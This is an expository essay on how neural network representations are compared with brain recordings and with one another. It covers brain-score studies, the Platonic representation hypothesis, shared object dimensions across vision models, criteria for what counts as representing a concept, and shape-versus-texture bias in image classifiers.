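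A string of nested parentheses has structure but no words or meaning. A model trained only on such strings cannot have learned what any sentence is about, so a reasonably good brain score must come from something simpler. The source may be a general ability to keep track of structure in sequences, or features such as sentence length that almost any sequence model preserves. Qu and colleagues conclude that brain scores can reveal structure common to natural languages, but that a high score alone is not enough to infer human-like processing.

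*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* provides contrary evidence. Parra's text models matched the Pereira data, but similar models trained on protein sequences did not.

The two studies may disagree partly because of how the models process English. Protein models usually have a vocabulary of single letters that stand for amino acids, so Parra's protein models may have received English sentences in a form that lost the words. If so, the low scores would be as much evidence that a model needs usable input as that it needs to have learned language.

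The way Parra split the data may also have widened the gap. Parra used five 80/20 splits and does not mention keeping each passage on one side of the split. If the sentences were shuffled, this would have helped the text models more, because a protein model cannot detect that neighbouring sentences share a topic.

Parra also found that setting the models' position information to zero lowered the correlations by up to 0.4. Parra takes this as a sign that sentence structure matters, but there are other possible explanations. The models had never worked without position information, so removing it may have damaged them. Position alone also predicts some of the responses in this dataset.

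Parra's result suggests that a good score is unlikely without training on language, while Qu and colleagues' result suggests that it is fairly likely. The second result matters more for claims based on the score alone, because one clear counterexample is enough to show that good scores do not require language training.

### Convergence on the structure of the world

Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the most ambitious explanation, the Platonic representation hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, models represent things more and more alike as they improve, even if their architectures, tasks and kinds of data differ, because they are all approaching the same representation of reality. The similarities between photographs in a vision model should then increasingly match the similarities between their captions in a language model.

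The evidence for this trend depends on the measure. Huh and colleagues found it when they compared nearest neighbours, the few items most similar to a given item in each model. The trend was very weak when they used centered kernel alignment, which compares all similarities at once. Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected for the models' width and depth and found that the trend disappears for some measures, leaving mainly the agreement on nearest neighbours.

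Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer a statistical model that would explain this pattern. They write a model's activations for an input $X$ as

$$f(X) = A\,\bigl(Z(X) \odot M(X)\bigr) + \eta(X).$$

$Z(X)$ is a list of ones and zeros that records which attributes the input has, such as "animal" or "striped". It is the same for every model. $M(X)$ lists how strongly a particular model represents each attribute, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. $A$ contains one direction in activation space for each attribute, and $\eta(X)$ is noise from limited training data. $A$, $M$ and $\eta$ differ from model to model.

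A model might be given three pictures: a zebra outdoors (animal, striped, outdoors), a horse outdoors (animal, outdoors) and a shirt (striped). If the attributes have perpendicular directions and there is no noise, the cosine of the angle between two activation vectors measures how similar the model's representations of the two pictures are.

| Strength of "striped" relative to the others | Zebra and horse | Zebra and shirt |
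|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| 1.2 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

In the first two models, the horse is the zebra's nearest neighbour, but how much closer it is than the shirt differs. Two models with the same attributes can therefore have the same neighbours but different overall geometries. In the third model, even the nearest neighbour is different. Bangachev and colleagues prove that neighbours stay nearly the same if noise is low, attribute directions are nearly at right angles to each other, and strengths stay within certain limits.

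Two tests gave results that fit parts of the account. The first used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as a combination of a few features from a large collection. The resulting features often agreed more between models than the original activations did, as expected if the attributes are what models share. In the second, language models and text-embedding models agreed more on common English words than on rare ones. This fits the noise term, which should shrink as a model trains on more examples.

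These tests support the claim that models share attributes, but they do not show where the attributes come from. $Z(X)$ depends only on the input, by assumption. Models trained on text and pictures made by people might share attributes because people chose what to write about and photograph, even if the world could be divided just as well in other ways.

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, extended the comparison to brains, using vision models and the NSD scans. Models that classified images more accurately were more like one another, and they also predicted brain responses better. Yu and colleagues explain all of this by the intrinsic dimension around individual images. They estimate it from the distances $d_1, \dots, d_K$ between an image's activation vector and those of its $K$ nearest neighbours,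 listed from nearest to farthest:

$$\text{dimension} \approx \frac{K-1}{\sum_{j<K}(\ln d_K - \ln d_j)}.$$

If the three nearest neighbours are at distances of 1, 2 and 4, the estimated dimension is about 1. If they are at 2, 3 and 4, it is about 2, because in more dimensions a larger share of the neighbours lies near the outer edge.

Models with a lower dimension matched the brain better, which is the opposite of what Cheng and colleagues found. Both results can be right, because the first comes from comparing different vision models, while Cheng and colleagues compared layers within language and speech models. A good image classifier may have a low dimension because it gives similar activations to images of the same category. So neither a high nor a low dimension can be a general sign that a network represents things as the brain does.

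### What vision models have in common

Such correlations do not show which distinctions the models share. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* looked for shared distinctions directly in the 162 models whose common dimensions help to predict macaque IT. The study broke down each model's similarity scores for 22,248 photographs into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a value of zero or more, and might be high for food and near zero for everything else. The study then paired the dimensions of every two models one to one and scored how consistently each dimension recurred, correcting for chance.

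The most universal dimension scored 0.54, whereas dimensions from repeated analyses of a single model typically matched at 0.84. People judged what the photographs with the highest values on each dimension had in common. They found no recognisable theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with only 4% of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% involved a kind of object or a concept. But the universal dimensions accounted for no more of a model's similarities than the others did, so they were not especially prominent.

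Architecture made no significant difference among 64 models trained to classify the same images, and in another comparison, neither did the size of the image collection. But a network trained only on faces scored 0.056 on average, while networks with the same design trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106. This suggests that shared data is at least part of the explanation.

The table shows that untrained versions of 79 architectures, with random weights, agreed with one another about as much as the trained models did.

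| Comparison | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Trained models with trained models | 0.196 |
| Untrained with untrained | 0.223 |
| Untrained with trained | 0.047 |
| Random noise with trained | 0.030 |

So networks can agree without having learned anything, presumably because they process the same photographs through similar operations. Agreement alone is poor evidence of shared concepts. But what the untrained networks shared was almost entirely different from what the trained ones shared, and less relevant to the brain. Untrained networks predicted macaque IT with an average correlation of 0.162, compared with 0.355 for trained ones. The more universal half of the trained models' dimensions also predicted IT better than the other half.

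Learning thus leads different networks to common distinctions that also help to predict activity in a monkey's brain. This is evidence for shared structure, and human choices about what to photograph cannot fully explain it, because the monkeys did not learn to see from internet photographs. But the test used pictures of everyday objects that people have names for, and most of the networks had learned from similar pictures, so it cannot show whether the agreement would hold for unfamiliar kinds of images.

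### What it takes to represent a concept

Harding (2023) proposed three criteria for saying that part of a language model represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the model must use this information, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. The first two criteria correspond to the property being decodable and used.

The third criterion separates representing something from merely indicating it, since only a representation can be mistaken. Smoke carries information about fire, but when the smoke comes from a stage machine, the mistake is made by the person who sees it and shouts "Fire!", not by the smoke. In the Othello experiments, an edited network chose moves that were legal on a different board from the one in the actual game, as one would expect if it misrepresented the board.

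Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, distinguish four relations that researchers look for. They define three of them with entropy $H$ and mutual information $I$. Here $r$ is the response, $s$ is the feature of interest and $n$ is some other feature. The last row of the table is a version of sensitivity that holds $n$ fixed.

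| Relation | Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | $I(s;r)\,/\,H(s)$ | How much of the uncertainty about the feature the response removes |
| Specificity | $I(s;r)\,/\,H(r)$ | How much of the response's variability the feature explains |
| Invariance | $1 - I(n;r \mid s)\,/\,H(r \mid s)$ | How little the other feature matters once $s$ is fixed |
| Conditional sensitivity | $I(s;r \mid n)\,/\,H(s \mid n)$ | How much the response reveals about $s$ once $n$ is fixed |

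The fourth relation, functionality, means that later processes use the response. Pohl and colleagues give no formula for functionality because it is causal, and interventions are the best evidence for it. What they call "specificity" is close to a target's prominence. A fit that is specific in the sense used for probes has high conditional sensitivity.

Their example is a brain response that might represent whether an apple is ripe. Half of the apples are ripe, 90% of the ripe ones are red and 90% of the unripe ones are green. If the response copies the colour, a decoder can use it to identify ripe apples with 90% accuracy, and both sensitivity and specificity are 0.53. But conditional sensitivity is 0, because apples of the same colour produce the same response whether or not they are ripe. Invariance to colour is also 0. A probe's accuracy corresponds to sensitivity, the only relation that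 decoding measures directly, so it would not show that the response tracks colour rather than ripeness.

Even for the brain, researchers often disagree about which feature a response represents. Parts of the parietal cortex respond to the number of items a person sees, and disrupting these areas impairs judgments of number. The response is therefore both sensitive and functional. But in one study that Pohl and colleagues cite, the number that produced the strongest response at a given site depended on the size of the items. The area may represent a mixture of number and size, at least when number doesn't matter for the task. A network that matched this area well would not necessarily share the concept of number, because the area may not represent number alone.

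### When ordinary images cannot decide

People and neural networks can agree on ordinary photographs but diverge on new images. Geirhos and colleagues (2018) tested people and image classifiers on 16 kinds of object, such as cats, elephants and bottles, and both could recognise these objects in ordinary photographs. The researchers then combined the shape of one object with the texture of another in new images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, while a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs chose it 22% of the time.

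Suppose we had only the ordinary photographs and wanted to know what "cat" means in each system. A cat's shape and a cat's texture always appear together in these photographs, so we could learn how each system treats images with both or neither, but not how it treats images with only one.

| | Cat's texture | Another texture |
|---|---|---|
| **Cat's shape** | Cat | Unknown |
| **Another shape** | Unknown | Not a cat |

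There are four ways to fill in the two unknown cells. A system might require a cat's shape, require a cat's texture, require both, or accept either. All four rules give the same answers on ordinary photographs. In general, if $u$ kinds of case remain untested, $2^u$ two-way distinctions fit everything observed.

Neither more photographs of the same kind nor a better mapping would help. If texture completely determines shape in a set of images, then $H(s \mid n)$ and $I(s;r \mid n)$ are both zero. Conditional sensitivity, the ratio $I(s;r \mid n) / H(s \mid n)$, is therefore undefined, so we cannot use these images to tell whether a response follows shape once texture is fixed. A linear map that predicts one system's "cat" signal from the other's would fit perfectly whichever of the four rules each system followed.

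The rules give different answers for images that mix shapes and textures. Texture has little effect on people's answers but a large effect on the network's. The network still seems to represent cats by Harding's first two criteria, because its activations carry information about cats in ordinary photographs and it uses that information to name them.

The third criterion is harder to apply. When a network labels a cat with elephant skin "elephant", it misrepresents the cat if its category is "elephant", but it is correct if its category is "thing with elephant skin". Its training does not determine which category it has, because both fit ordinary photographs of elephants equally well. People call the answer a mistake because they judge it by their own concept.

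Geirhos and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on images whose textures they had replaced with the styles of random paintings. This network chose the shape 81% of the time, so changing the training data brought the distinction it draws much closer to people's. But the test images cover only one way in which the network and people could differ. They might still disagree about, for example, a statue of a cat or a cat seen from below.

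No finite set of tests can rule out every such difference, even between people. Two people who agree about every cat they have seen might disagree about a newly bred hybrid, so it would be unreasonable to require a network to agree with people about every possible case. A fairer standard is whether a network disagrees with people more than people disagree with one another on cases chosen because the plausible rules give different answers.
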